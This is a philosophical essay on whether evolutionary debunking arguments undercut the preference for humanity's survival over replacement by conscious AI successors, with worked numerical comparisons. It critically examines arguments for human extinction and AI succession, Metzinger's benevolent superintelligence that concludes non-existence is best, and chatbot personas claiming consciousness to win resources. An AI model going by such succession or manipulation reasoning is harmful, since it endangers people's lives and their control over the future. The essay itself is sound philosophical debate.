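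The usual defence is to compare moral intuition with perception, which nobody can show to be reliable without trusting some of what they perceive. On this view, if that circularity does not require people to stop trusting their eyes, it should not require them to stop trusting their moral intuitions either. Pellegrino similarly thinks that the global debunking argument is either a minor point about a few beliefs or the familiar sceptical worry that people might always be mistaken.

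Perception is much easier to check than moral intuition. People can compare sight with touch, and they can predict an eclipse and then watch it happen. Still, a demand for proof from wholly neutral premises is too strong, because no basic source of belief could meet it.

But lacking a neutral proof that a source is reliable is different from having positive evidence that it is unreliable, and Kahane criticises de Lazari-Radek and Singer for overlooking this. Pam, the woman who ate the mushrooms, has a specific reason to doubt what she saw. She cannot reason that there is a kangaroo in the kitchen, that she believes there is one, and that her eyes must therefore be working well. Nor does it help her to say that everyone has to trust their eyes in the end.

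So the comparison with perception helps Enoch most when his opponent doubts all moral beliefs and has no particular evidence of error. The critic of valuing human survival claims to have evidence that in-group bias produces the preference and has often misled people. If that evidence is good, a defender can't answer it by assuming that human survival is good. They need support from their other values, just as Pam needs her burglar alarm. If the evidence is weak, as it is for (b), the defender has less to answer and doesn't need Enoch's premise to keep the belief.

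Critics face the same restriction. A successionist who thinks the spread of intelligent life is good cannot assume that it is good in order to explain why evolution would have made people right about this.

### Whose survival is good

Even if everyone grants Enoch's premise, it may not be enough to defend a preference for human survival, because "survival is good" could mean at least four things.

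The premise that survival is good could mean that it is good for an individual to stay alive. This fits evolution fairly well, because a creature usually has to stay alive to have offspring. It also gives people a reason not to kill one another. But in the painless replacement described earlier, the last humans die of old age, so nobody's life is cut short. A premise about individual survival therefore gives no reason to object to the replacement.

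The premise could also cover a person's children and other relatives, because selection favours helping them. That would support the belief that parents should protect their children, but in the painless case people freely choose not to have any. Enoch also treats reproduction as good, at least compared with infertility, which might suggest that something goes wrong when a whole population stops having children. But hardly anyone thinks that people who choose not to have children make their lives worse or do something bad. If reproduction is good because people want children, it loses that value when they stop wanting them.

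On another reading, the assumption is that the survival of the human species is good. A defender of human survival needs this reading, but it is very close to (b), so the critic can fairly say it begs the question. Enoch's explanation also no longer works on this reading, because evolution does not aim at the survival of the species, even metaphorically.

Lastly, the premise could be that survival is good for any being whose life has value. This is perhaps the most natural reading, since Enoch allows that survival may be good because it makes other good things possible. A long life gives a human time for friendship and music, and it would give a conscious AI successor time for whatever is good in its life. The premise then counts against destroying humans and against deleting AI successors, but it gives no reason to create one rather than the other.

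The premise that survival is good is therefore hardest to accept on the only reading that supports the preference for human survival. Someone who moves from "my survival is good" to "our survival is good" has added a claim about the species that needs its own defence.

### Benatar on optimism

A more radical debunking argument casts doubt on whether it is good to go on existing at all. The philosopher David Benatar holds anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, which introduces a conversation with him, summarises this as the idea that safeguarding the interests of the unborn may require that they never exist.

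In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. One of his arguments is that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. On this view, someone who is never born avoids all pain without missing out on anything.

Most people reply that they are glad to be alive. Benatar answers that people are unreliable judges of their own lives. They remember good experiences better than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it will. They get used to hardship and stop noticing it. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares. He thinks evolution would favour such optimism, since people who saw their lives as bad would be less inclined to go on living and have children.

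This is a debunking argument because it implies that selection would have made people think their lives were good even if they were bad. If it works, it undercuts people's testimony about their lives, but Benatar needs his other arguments to show that those lives are bad.

The size of the bias also matters. Suppose someone remembers 60 good hours and 20 bad ones from the past month. If they have forgotten half of the bad hours, there were 40, and the good hours still outnumber the bad. If they have forgotten three quarters, there were 80, and the bad hours outnumber the good. We can know that people are optimistic without knowing which case is typical.

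Benatar's critics can also ask what people are supposed to be wrong about. A man who forgets how often he had headaches last year makes a factual error. But if he remembers the headaches and still thinks the year was worth living through because he finished building a boat, he is less clearly mistaken. On some theories of well-being, his satisfaction helped make the year good, so optimism improves his life as well as his opinion of it. This reply is weaker if only feelings matter, because later satisfaction can't change how the headaches felt.

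### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a similar suspicion about the will to live. In a thought experiment, Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than humans and reasons better about ethics. It is benevolent and respects human interests and values, so it is not the hostile AI that many people fear. It then reasons roughly as follows:

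1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more often than they are able to recognise, and their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
2. Suffering is not just the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a loss of control.
3. Humans half recognise this when they judge it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
4. So their own values, made consistent, give priority to reducing suffering.
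5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. So it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

Humans cannot accept this conclusion, however good the arguments, because of what Metzinger calls existence bias. He defines it as a readiness to "do almost anything to prolong our own existence", which evolution has built into the nervous system. He compares it to the craving for existence that the Buddha described. The superintelligence has no such bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. Metzinger expects that humans would declare war on it.

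His aim is to show that a being could become an anti-natalist out of compassion, without any error in its programming, not to predict that this will happen. He also distinguishes anti-natalism from killing. Anti-natalists generally want humanity to end peacefully by having no more children. Humanity ends the same way in the painless replacement case, but anti-natalism does not require AI successors.

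Metzinger admits that the claim about how much creatures suffer may be false, or that people could make it false in their own case. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give human lives a positive balance, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He adds that the suffering of wild animals would remain.

The step from 5 to 6 is also open to doubt. If nobody can suffer from not existing, nobody can benefit from it either, since there is nobody there to benefit, so it is odd to say that non-existence is in a future being's interest. Metzinger could say instead that a world without the suffering is better, but that is a claim about worlds, and people who value happiness or humanity's existence may judge worlds differently.

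Lukas Gloor thinks the idea of existence bias has substantial merit, but he criticizes the way Metzinger sets up the superintelligence. *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* mainly objects that asking an AI to work out "ethics" leaves too much open, because its makers first have to decide what they mean by the word. If the AI infers people's values from what they choose, it will never find that they have an existence bias, because it will count their choice to go on living as evidence of what they value. If it works out what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it can resolve their inconsistencies in many different ways. Its verdict will partly reflect decisions its makers made beforehand.

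Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A mountaineer may accept cold, fear and exhaustion because she wants to reach the summit. An AI that adds up only her feelings might conclude that she is acting against her interests. Gloor therefore asks whether people should treat their preference for existence as a possible bias, or as an axiom they are not willing to question.

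This question is especially pressing for Metzinger because he rejects moral realism. He thinks moral sentences are neither true nor false, and the superintelligence only tries to make people's existing values consistent. He therefore has to argue that existence bias conflicts with other things people care about more, rather than that it leads them away from an independent moral truth. This may be true of some people, but others may find, after reflecting on all their values, that wanting to exist is one of the strongest.

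### A problem for successionists as well

Existence bias, as Metzinger defines it, concerns a person's own existence. Someone could be ready to die and still hope that humanity continues. To debunk that hope, Metzinger would have to show that it is an extension of the wish to live, perhaps because people feel that they live on through others, but he doesn't argue for this.

Metzinger's and Benatar's arguments can still undermine the preference indirectly, by discrediting the belief that human lives are good enough to be worth continuing. But this does not favour AI successors in the way that evidence of group bias would. If the preference came from group bias, people would be wrongly favouring humans over other beings with equally good lives. Benatar and Metzinger doubt that human lives are good at all, and that doubt applies to any being whose life is like a human one.

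A simple calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose an average life contains 3 units of happiness and 2 units of suffering, and suffering counts k times as much as happiness. The value of the life is then

3 − 2k.

If k is 1, each life is worth 1, and a civilisation of AI successors with ten times as many such lives is worth ten times as much as a human one. If k is 2, each life is worth −1, and the larger civilisation is ten times as bad as the human one. A successionist who welcomes AI successors because there could be so many of them relies on the belief that lives like ours have a positive balance. Benatar and Metzinger claim that evolution would have given people that belief whether or not it was true.

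Metzinger draws this conclusion himself. He has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because creating it might increase suffering enormously, for example if minds that find their own existence painful or humiliating were copied again and again. He leaves open whether engineers could build a self-conscious AI that reliably did not suffer, and thinks governments should fund research on the question. If k is 2, such AI successors would be better than humans with lives like those in the example. But to someone who cares only about preventing suffering, they would be no better than an empty planet.

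## Whether a preference can be debunked at all

People can want humanity to survive without claiming that its survival is good. Debunking arguments target beliefs, so it is unclear how one would apply to someone who claims only to want this.

### Wanting and believing

A liking for sweet food has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Sugar is rich in energy, and ancestors who sought out ripe fruit probably did better than those who ignored it. Someone who learns this doesn't discover that they were wrong to like honey, because liking honey is not a belief about it. If they also believed that anything so pleasant must be healthy, the explanation gives them a reason to doubt that belief.

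Kahane describes a similar case. People find some faces beautiful because they evolved to notice signs of health and fertility in possible mates. Knowing this can make people uneasy, but the faces need not look any less beautiful to them. According to Kahane, a debunking argument cannot show that such an attitude is unjustified, though it can discredit a person's belief that the attitude is justified.

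The difference matters when someone compares futures. In the earlier example, the human future fell below the AI successors' future when an evolutionary explanation lowered a person's credence that human continuation has special worth. Suppose instead that the person does not believe it has special worth but wants humanity to continue, and that this wish adds 40 to the human future's score. The human future then scores 130, with 90 for its well-being and 40 for the wish. Hearing the explanation does not change this score, because the wish involves no credence to lower.

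Nina Panickssery, who wrote the post behind the forum discussion quoted earlier, defends her view in roughly this way in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (Panickssery, 2025). She says people usually object that defining value to require biological humans is arbitrary. She thinks this misses the point, because she is stating a preference, not defining value. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she complains that successionists ask people to make a similar choice for the species.

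One commenter on Panickssery's post states the general principle more boldly, writing that final goals need no justification and have moral weight simply because people have them. The second part is a moral claim rather than just a preference, so critics can challenge it like any other moral belief. Panickssery's position is safer from debunking as long as she makes no such claim.

### When values depend on attitudes

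Someone who claims that human survival is good may still be able to answer the debunking argument. If the truth about value depends on people's attitudes, as Street concluded from her dilemma, evolution helped to create that truth by shaping those attitudes. Similarly, a novelist who maps an imaginary island creates the facts about it, so she cannot misplace its harbour the way a sailor guessing at a real coastline probably would. People can still be wrong on Street's view, because a value judgement can clash with the rest of their values, just as the novelist's map can contradict an earlier one.

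Debunkers therefore have to assume realism. Kahane notes the odd result that someone who came to accept realism might also have to change their views on practical questions, such as whether to give special weight to their own interests. Debunking arguments also have no force against an opponent who has always rejected realism. Kahane's example is Bernard Williams, who on this account had no reason to be impressed when Singer used evolution to discredit intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism.

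Richard Joyce doubts that every form of anti-realism escapes debunking so easily. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), he discusses how a debunking strategy could work even if moral statements express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs, as noncognitivists hold.

Fear shows how an attitude might be open to this kind of criticism. Fearing a spider differs from believing it is dangerous, since many people fear spiders they know to be harmless. Yet we call some fears reasonable and others unreasonable, and someone who learns that hypnosis caused their fear may decide it deserves no weight. Many noncognitivists want to keep the ordinary practice of calling moral judgements justified or mistaken, so they may also have to accept that a judgement can lose its justification because of its origin.

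Kahane mentions Joyce's doubt but says it does not affect his argument, which requires only that some forms of anti-realism can block the debunking. He also reports that Street later clarified that she counts some sophisticated forms of noncognitivism as realism. Calling oneself an anti-realist is therefore not enough to avoid debunking. If a person says that humanity ought to survive and that anyone who disagrees is making a mistake, a debunker can attack that claim even if the person denies that it describes an independent fact.

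Panickssery mostly avoids saying this. She expects other people to agree with her about the species because they share her preference, not because they have grasped a truth.

### Brandt's test

A preference can be criticized even if it is neither true nor false. Someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water should stop wanting to when they learn that it contains bleach. The American philosopher Richard Brandt extended this idea to things people want for their own sake. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person vividly and repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind at times when those facts could affect what they want. Other people may not sway them with praise, threats or loaded language. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as irrational if the process would extinguish it and rational otherwise.

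The test asks whether a desire would last, not where it came from, so an evolutionary origin does not count against a desire. An evolved desire may even do better than a learned one, since information has little effect on hunger or on love for one's children. Brandt thought the desires most likely to fail were those with one of these faults:

- The desire depends on a false belief.
- The person picked it up from parents, teachers or others, and could not have acquired it through their own experience of the thing.
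- It generalises from untypical examples, as when a child who was bitten by one dog avoids all dogs for life.
- Early deprivation has exaggerated it, as when someone who grew up poor hoards money they will never need.

Some people's preference for human survival probably depends on a false belief, or would if machines turned out to be conscious. O'Neill, who thinks no machine will ever feel joy or pain, might change his mind about AI successors if he learned that they could. People may also have borrowed the preference, since the studies of children suggest that they learn to put humans first from those around them. Someone who did so might stop after considering what they were weighing. Untypical examples are also a problem, because most people get their picture of AI successors from films and chatbots, which may be a very poor guide to the beings in the painless replacement case.

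Fully testing the preference would require many facts that nobody has yet, including what the successors are like. One commenter on Panickssery's post says that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that it brought him the same joy as watching a young human play and learn. He thinks people might create beings who evoke more love than humans do. If he is right, some people would stop preferring humans after meeting such beings.

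Panickssery has done part of the trial herself by considering unusual cases. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation produces and endorses the next, as happened when ape-like ancestors evolved into humans. She rejects something more like a world in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might accept descendants who evolved inside a computer from faithful copies of her family, as long as every life in between was fully real. She is unsure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became a distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step.

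After these cases, her preference is mainly an attachment to descent and continuity, with less concern for human bodies than her phrase "biological humans" might suggest. Another commenter asks whether she cares about DNA, shared culture or an unbroken chain of free choices, and whether an adopted child from a genetically distant population would count. A third person replies that the central members of "my kind" are people he loves, or people who love a certain kind of enlightenment morality. An AI could meet that description, so his preference is closer to attitude (d), that beings with human values should shape the future, than to (b), that the continued existence of humanity is good in itself.

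People who welcome AI successors can apply the test to their own preference too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) asks why successionist ideas spread, setting aside whether they are true. He lists several pressures, including the dilemma AI builders face, sadness at becoming obsolete, and worry about being on the wrong side of history. If an engineer found that successionism appealed to them mainly because it made their job easier to live with, they would have reason to wonder whether the appeal would last.

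Brandt's test has weaknesses. A couple who vividly imagined every hour of night feeding might stop wanting a baby, without having been wrong to want one. The result may also depend on who is reflecting. One commenter says that between 2010 and 2025 he changed in ways that he resisted for months and now fully endorses, and he expects further changes that would horrify him today. Someone who now prefers human survival could likewise lose that preference, and would then approve of the change. It is not obvious why they should defer to that later self. Brandt can answer that his test adds only facts, not years of new influences, but people seldom learn important facts without changing in other ways.

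### What a bare preference cannot do

If Panickssery says only that she wants humanity to continue, she gives someone who wants something else no reason to agree. A successionist can reply that he wants AI successors. Neither has then shown the other to be mistaken, and they can settle the disagreement only by bargaining, voting or fighting.

One commenter proposes that people with ordinary human attachments get everything within a billion light years, and that impartial people who do not mind what minds are made of get the rest. Another replies that the first group would be risking everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. A third argues that dividing up space cannot settle some conflicts. No amount of territory elsewhere will satisfy a person who cannot bear the destruction of the Earth's ecosystems, or one who cannot bear the suffering of the animals in them.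 The same may be true of someone who wants humans to survive and someone who thinks that creating unenhanced humans is cruel.

Panickssery thinks most people share her preference, at least where their own descendants are concerned, and hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end. If she is right, that is a strong practical reason not to replace humanity against people's wishes. This reason doesn't apply in the painless case, where people no longer want descendants, and it would no longer hold if opinion changed.

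In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams's argument that critics of the preference for humans have no firmer foundation for their values than those who hold the preference. The critics say that consciousness or rationality matters and species does not. They can justify this by saying that people care about those properties, but people care about humanity too. Otherwise they have to say that the properties are simply better, which Williams thought assumes a cosmic order of value. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that suffering can be bad in itself without any such order. His reply depends on reasons that apply to people whatever they want, and Williams did not believe in such reasons.

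### The racist's preference

A racist can also say that he simply prefers his own kind. But Williams thought that racists usually either discriminate without stating their reasons or offer reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations. People who favour humans, by contrast, openly give "it's a human being" as their reason and tend not to look for a further one. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, since a racist could drop the rationalisations and treat race as a reason in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how the two attitudes actually work and did not claim that they had to work that way.

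Brandt's test supports both of them. Most actual racists would probably fail it. If their preference depends on false beliefs about intelligence or crime, on what their parents told them, or on a few bad encounters, bringing the facts vividly to mind should weaken it. But a racist with no false beliefs, whose preference survived every fact about the people he disliked, would count as rational. The preference for human survival may pass more often, but passing cannot show that a preference is morally acceptable.

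People can also judge a preference by its effects. *Genealogy beyond Debunking* (Prescott-Couch, 2023) considers Nietzsche's claim that a history of morality should help to assess the value of moral values, and examines how people might use history to assess beliefs, practices and institutions in this way. A history of racial loyalty would include slavery and segregation, which are reason enough to reject it whether or not any racist held a false belief.

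However, a preference about who exists in the future may harm nobody. A man might hope that in five hundred years everyone on Earth will be white, and a woman from a small ethnic group might hope that her people will still exist. Neither wants anyone to be hurt or coerced, and both would pass Brandt's test. Most people would find his hope repugnant and sympathise with hers. He wants other groups to be gone, while she wants hers to be among those that remain. Wanting the future to include humans, and not only AI successors, is more like her hope, because a future with both would satisfy it.

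One commenter on Panickssery's post defends a stronger preference, for humans to exist instead of AIs, by arguing that AIs who never exist have no wishes to frustrate. This defence would also excuse the man, because the people he hopes will never be born have no wishes either. The comparison with the woman is also weaker if humans and AI successors compete for the same resources. A commenter who is not a successionist admits that filling the world with humans and leaving no room for conscious AIs would sacrifice other things he values, such as joy in all its forms and diversity of thought.

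Williams saw a further difference between racism and favouring humans over animals. Oppressed people eventually demand to know why others treat them as they do, whereas animals never will. AI successors could make the same demand. If conscious machines asked why their pain counted for less, a human who answered only "because you are not one of us" would be giving the answer a racist gives, and the machines would be able to dispute it.

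## Whether debunking favours AI successors

Suppose the debunking argument succeeds, and people give up the belief that human survival is better than replacement by AI successors because in-group bias explains it and nothing else supports it. The evolutionary explanation has undercut a reason to prefer a human future, but it hasn't shown that a human future is no better, so a successionist who wants these people to welcome AI successors needs a further argument.

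### When one of two intuitions fails

Jaquet describes a way to take that step. He thinks undercutting can achieve more in ethics than in most other subjects, because ethical thinking consists largely of making intuitive judgements fit together. When two of those judgements conflict, as they often do, discovering that one is untrustworthy strengthens the case for the other.

In the case of animals, two other intuitions conflict with the intuition that humans matter more. One is that it would be wrong to neglect the interests of intelligent, peaceful aliens. The other is that merely biological features, such as skin colour, sex or weight, have no bearing on how much consideration someone deserves. If tribalism discredits the intuition that humans matter more, the other two remain, and Jaquet provisionally concludes that speciesism is wrong.

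He adds that philosophers who debate speciesism should be especially wary of their intuitions. Favouritism grows stronger when the boundary between groups is more noticeable, and the debate is about "us" humans and "them", the animals. A debate about whether AIs should replace us also separates "us" from "them", so people may feel most attached to humanity while discussing its replacement.

But Jaquet's method works for animals partly because his question has only two answers. Either human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals or they don't, so whatever weakens the case for one answer helps the other. Comparing the human future with the AI successors' future allows a third answer, that the two are equally good. Someone who gives up the belief that the human future is better still has to decide whether the AI successors' future is better or just as good, and that depends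 on their remaining intuitions.

### What the remaining intuitions support

The intuition about aliens extends to conscious machines. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any morally relevant way, and that such AIs would deserve similar moral consideration. But this is a claim about how to treat AIs once they exist. If peaceful aliens arrived and asked for somewhere to live, humans ought to weigh their interests fairly and perhaps give them some land. It would not follow that humans should die out to make more room for them, so the intuition favours neither future.

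The intuition that biology is irrelevant can apply to whole futures as well as to individuals. It then implies that a good life is worth as much in a machine as in a human, which supports indifference between human and AI successors. It can't justify favouring AI successors, because being made of silicon is no more of a merit than being made of flesh. A person who gives up their preference for humans on this ground and then decides that machines are the nobler kind of being has replaced one bias about physical makeup with another.

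Hopster defends equal consideration of interests partly by arguing that it fits values people already hold, such as fairness and non-discrimination, and their usual disapproval of favouritism. This gives the principle some support besides intuition. But fairness concerns how to treat those who have a claim on us, and uncreated beings do not obviously have a claim to be created. If people freely decide not to make AI successors, it is hard to say whom they have treated unfairly.

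Only one familiar intuition clearly points towards AI successors, and it does so on a condition. Most people think a future with better lives in it is, other things equal, a better future. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, builds an argument on a principle of this kind:

1. If people can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
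2. Replacing the human species with something better may be one way to do this.
3. In the not-too-distant future, people will plausibly be able to create artificially intelligent creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
4. So people should engineer their own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

Evolution does not appear in this argument. A debunking argument could help Shiller by removing an objection, but his conclusion rests on the claims that the creatures would have better lives and that they count among the "future generations" to whom people owe a better world. A woman saving for her grandchildren would not think someone had done them a favour by arranging for happier strangers to exist instead.

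Some intuitions in favour of humanity may also survive debunking. Someone may see a special loss in the end of humanity, as they would in the end of zebras, and so regret even a painless replacement. A debunking argument about tribalism doesn't affect that reason, but they would also have to regret the extinction of AI successors once there were any.

### Two futures in numbers

Suppose the well-being in a human future is 1 and the well-being in a future of AI successors is 1.2. If human continuation has special worth, it adds another 0.5. Let p be a person's credence that it has this special worth. If they weight the extra value by p, then:

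Human future = 1 + 0.5p

AI successors = 1.2

They should prefer the human future when 1 + 0.5p is greater than 1.2, which is whenever p is above 0.4.

In the earlier calculation, an evolutionary explanation lowered a person's credence from 0.75 to 0.5. Here, the same drop lowers the value of the human future from 1.375 to 1.25. That is more than 1.2, so the person should still prefer the human future.

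Someone who had more doubts to begin with could change their mind. Suppose their credence would be 0.3 without the intuition. With the same probabilities as before, the intuition raises it to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56, and the human future is worth about 1.28. The evolutionary explanation then returns their credence to 0.3 and lowers the value of the human future to 1.15, so they should prefer the AI successors.

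A fall in credence reverses the ranking only if the value of the AI successors' future lies between the old and new values of the human future. For a fall from 0.75 to 0.5, that means between 1.25 and 1.375. If the value is 1.2, the human future still ranks higher after the debunking argument, and if it is 1.5, the AI successors' future already ranked higher before it.

In the calculations so far, the AI successors were certain to have well-being. Suppose instead that there is a 0.8 chance they have well-being and a 0.2 chance they feel nothing. Their future is then worth 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, and the human future is better even if p is 0. A person who sees no special worth in human continuation would have to be more than 83% sure that the AI successors had well-being before preferring them. If p is 0.3, the person would have to be about 96% sure. If there is instead a 0.2 chance that the AI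 successors are miserable, with a value of −1.2, their future is worth 0.96 − 0.24, or 0.72.

A successionist can reply that 1.2 is far too low. AI successors might live on planets where humans could not, and there might be vastly more of them. If their well-being were 12, a 0.8 chance of it would be worth 9.6, and the human future would be worth less than that even if p were 1.

The case for succession therefore depends mainly on the figures for well-being, and the evolution of group loyalty is no evidence about those. Shiller can justify a high figure by assuming people will be able to choose the creatures' traits. But people with that ability might choose usefulness or obedience over happiness. Technology that powerful might also improve human lives, which would raise the figure for the human future.

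People also can't find out whether AIs have well-being just by asking them. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes pressures that distort the answers in both directions. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may trigger people's protective instincts and so get more of their time and resources, which helps it spread. But companies often instruct their AIs to deny being conscious. Under either pressure, an AI would give the same answer whether or not it was conscious, so the answer is poor evidence.

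### Debunking the wish for AI successors

People's enthusiasm for AI successors also has causes, and Kulveit's essay is mostly about those causes. He thinks most people who build advanced AI know the argument that humans may not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own. They are working to create such minds anyway, and like nearly everyone else they want to be the heroes of their own stories. This conflict is a case of cognitive dissonance, like that of people who love animals and eat them. Kulveit expects the discomfort to grow as more powerful AI gets closer, and to be worst among people close to those building it.

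Kulveit then treats the spread of ideas as a kind of evolution. People combine and alter the ideas they hear. Most of the new versions disappear, but one that relieves a common discomfort can spread whether or not it is true. An idea that appealed to AI builders would make them heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future, and successionism does all three. The ideas that responsible people should build AI first, or that the danger is small, also relieve the discomfort. Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common results.

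A critic could turn this explanation into a debunking argument:

1. AI builders are drawn to successionism because it relieves the conflict between their work and their fears.
2. It would relieve that conflict whether or not replacing humanity would be good.
3. So the fact that they are drawn to it is no evidence that replacing humanity would be good.

Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he does not claim to refute them this way.

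The weak point of the argument is its causal premise, which Kulveit supports with quotations from AI enthusiasts, not with surveys or experiments. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years, as he would expect. But they may have spread because people found the arguments for them convincing, or because AI improved and more people began to think about the question. Successionist views also vary widely. The paper describes some successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but also more extreme examples such as Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. Engineers' guilt is unlikely to explain all of these views.

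Even an engineer who feels the conflict may not have become a successionist because of it. Hill and Bertrand (2020) make a similar point in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* against Jaquet's earlier argument about meat-eaters. They suggest that people already believe humans matter more, and that dissonance only strengthens the belief. Likewise, an engineer may have become a successionist through utilitarian philosophy as a student, and working on AI may only have made him surer. The debunking argument would then discredit only his extra confidence.

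Discomfort can also lead people to favour humans over AI. A translator who fears that AI will make her skills worthless can comfort herself by thinking that no machine could ever matter as much as a person. If wanting to feel better discredits the engineer's opinion, it also discredits hers.

### Parental feeling and admiration for power

Kulveit also lists older ideas from which people could assemble a successionist ideology. One is that AIs are our children and should naturally inherit the world. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calls future machines "mind children" and says he is less alarmed by them than many people are. The computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly says that parents guide and teach their children instead of controlling them like machines, and that the same will be true of AI.

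Evolution can explain the appeal of comparing AI successors to children more easily than it can explain attachment to the human species. Selection strongly favours parents who look after their young, whether or not the young deserve to inherit anything. The instinct can also misfire, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. A critic who dismisses loyalty to humanity as a misdirected group instinct should therefore be at least as suspicious of tenderness towards machines. However, nobody has shown that parental feeling led Moravec or Sutton to their views. They may have reached those views for other reasons and found the comparison apt afterwards.

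Someone can also defend duties to AIs without relying on parental love. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if people created AIs with the same moral standing as humans, they would probably have additional obligations to those AIs because they had created them. Explaining where parental love comes from wouldn't answer that argument. But such obligations don't require humans to let AIs replace them, just as parents who owe their children food and an education don't have to give up their home to them.

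Admiration for power may also attract people to AI successors. Kulveit compares some of the enthusiasm for AI with the Italian Futurists' celebration of speed, struggle and the victory of the strong. He quotes Daniel Faggella, an advocate of succession, who writes of a being "above man as man is above rodents". Such admiration could have evolved because people who sided with the strongest member of their group were probably safer, whether or not that person deserved to win, but this is conjecture. One of Kulveit's examples also fits badly. He quotes a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who may well admire conquerors but writes that humans will always be the masters of technology.

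Some people welcome AI successors because they think history is heading that way, but an outcome does not become good by being inevitable. Kulveit adds that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand the arc of history. Like Jaquet's argument from the bad record of tribalism, this objection depends on which cases are counted. Kulveit suspects that a great many large-scale ideologies make such claims, so a fair record would have to include the harmless ones.

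If these explanations are correct, people who favour AI successors out of relief, tenderness or awe can no longer count those feelings as support for their view. This doesn't give them a reason to think human survival is better, but they may have to revise their estimates. Suppose wishful thinking has led an engineer to put the well-being of AI successors at 1.2 when his evidence supports only 1.1. If his credence p in the special worth of human continuation is 0.3, he values the human future at 1.15, so correcting the mistake would lead him to rank the human future higher. Shiller's argument is harder to debunk this way, because a person who has never built an AI and feels nothing for machines can still examine its premises.

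### Reasons the argument leaves alone

People have several reasons to keep humanity going that do not depend on the species having special worth, and these reasons would remain even if p fell to 0.

The most urgent is that living people have a claim not to be killed or pushed aside. Kulveit thinks that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could therefore get their way mainly by force or trickery. Successionists can answer that they want only a replacement that people freely accept. Shiller's argument requires that people now alive lose comparatively little, which rules out a violent takeover. Successionists can also say, as Barnett does, that living people would benefit from the medical advances that AI could bring.

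This answer is good enough for the replacement described earlier, but that case was designed to be painless. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen if nobody tries to prevent them are good. Someone who wants to let succession happen without interference has to defend the form it would probably take, including its effects on people who object.

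Many people also have plans that extend beyond their own lives, such as planting oak woods, founding schools or leaving unfinished research to their students. Others normally respect such plans without asking what caused them. For example, a woman can leave her money to a donkey sanctuary without a court asking how she came to be fond of donkeys. An evolutionary explanation of why people want descendants would therefore not entitle anyone to ignore their plans for those descendants.

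A successionist can reply that AI successors could finish the research and look after the woods. That would satisfy some planners, but people who found schools almost always do so to teach children, and maintaining the building after there are no children left would not fulfil that plan. A better reply is that one generation's plans cannot bind all later ones. If people gradually stop wanting children, their great-grandparents' plans for descendants do not oblige them to have any.

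Kulveit extends the argument to the dead, saying that human extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled and sacrificed to get us here. But most of those people were trying to feed their own families, not to preserve a species. They also had firm wishes about religion and marriage that their descendants ignore without much guilt. Kulveit also says that the humans now alive have no right to choose extinction for all the humans who might exist in future. A successionist can answer that deciding never to create AI successors would also be making a choice for all the AIs that might have existed.

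The irreversibility of extinction is harder to answer. People can change their minds later if they keep humanity going, but nobody can easily undo extinction. Kulveit points out that people do not yet understand consciousness, meaning or value very well, so they might destroy something whose importance they had not recognised. Even someone who sees no special worth in human continuation therefore has a reason to wait.

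Suppose again that p is 0 and that there is a 0.8 chance that AI successors would have well-being. Replacing humanity now is worth 0.96, and keeping it permanently is worth 1. But suppose people could first find out whether AIs have well-being. They would then choose the AI successors if the answer was yes and humans if it was no:

Waiting = 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16

Waiting is the best of the three options because it preserves the chance of a better future without the risk of handing the world to machines that feel nothing. The calculation assumes that research could settle the question, and it leaves out whatever people would lose while they wait.

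Successionists can question whether the loss would be complete. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments people give in debates about AI risk, attributes to four speakers the argument that machines could carry life from Earth and the human legacy into space even if biological humans died out. It also records the argument that missions led by AI could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. Future AIs might even use the DNA to bring humans back, but this would depend on the AIs' goals, and the new humans would grow up without human parents or a living human culture. These are good arguments for sending machines into space as insurance, but not for ending humanity.

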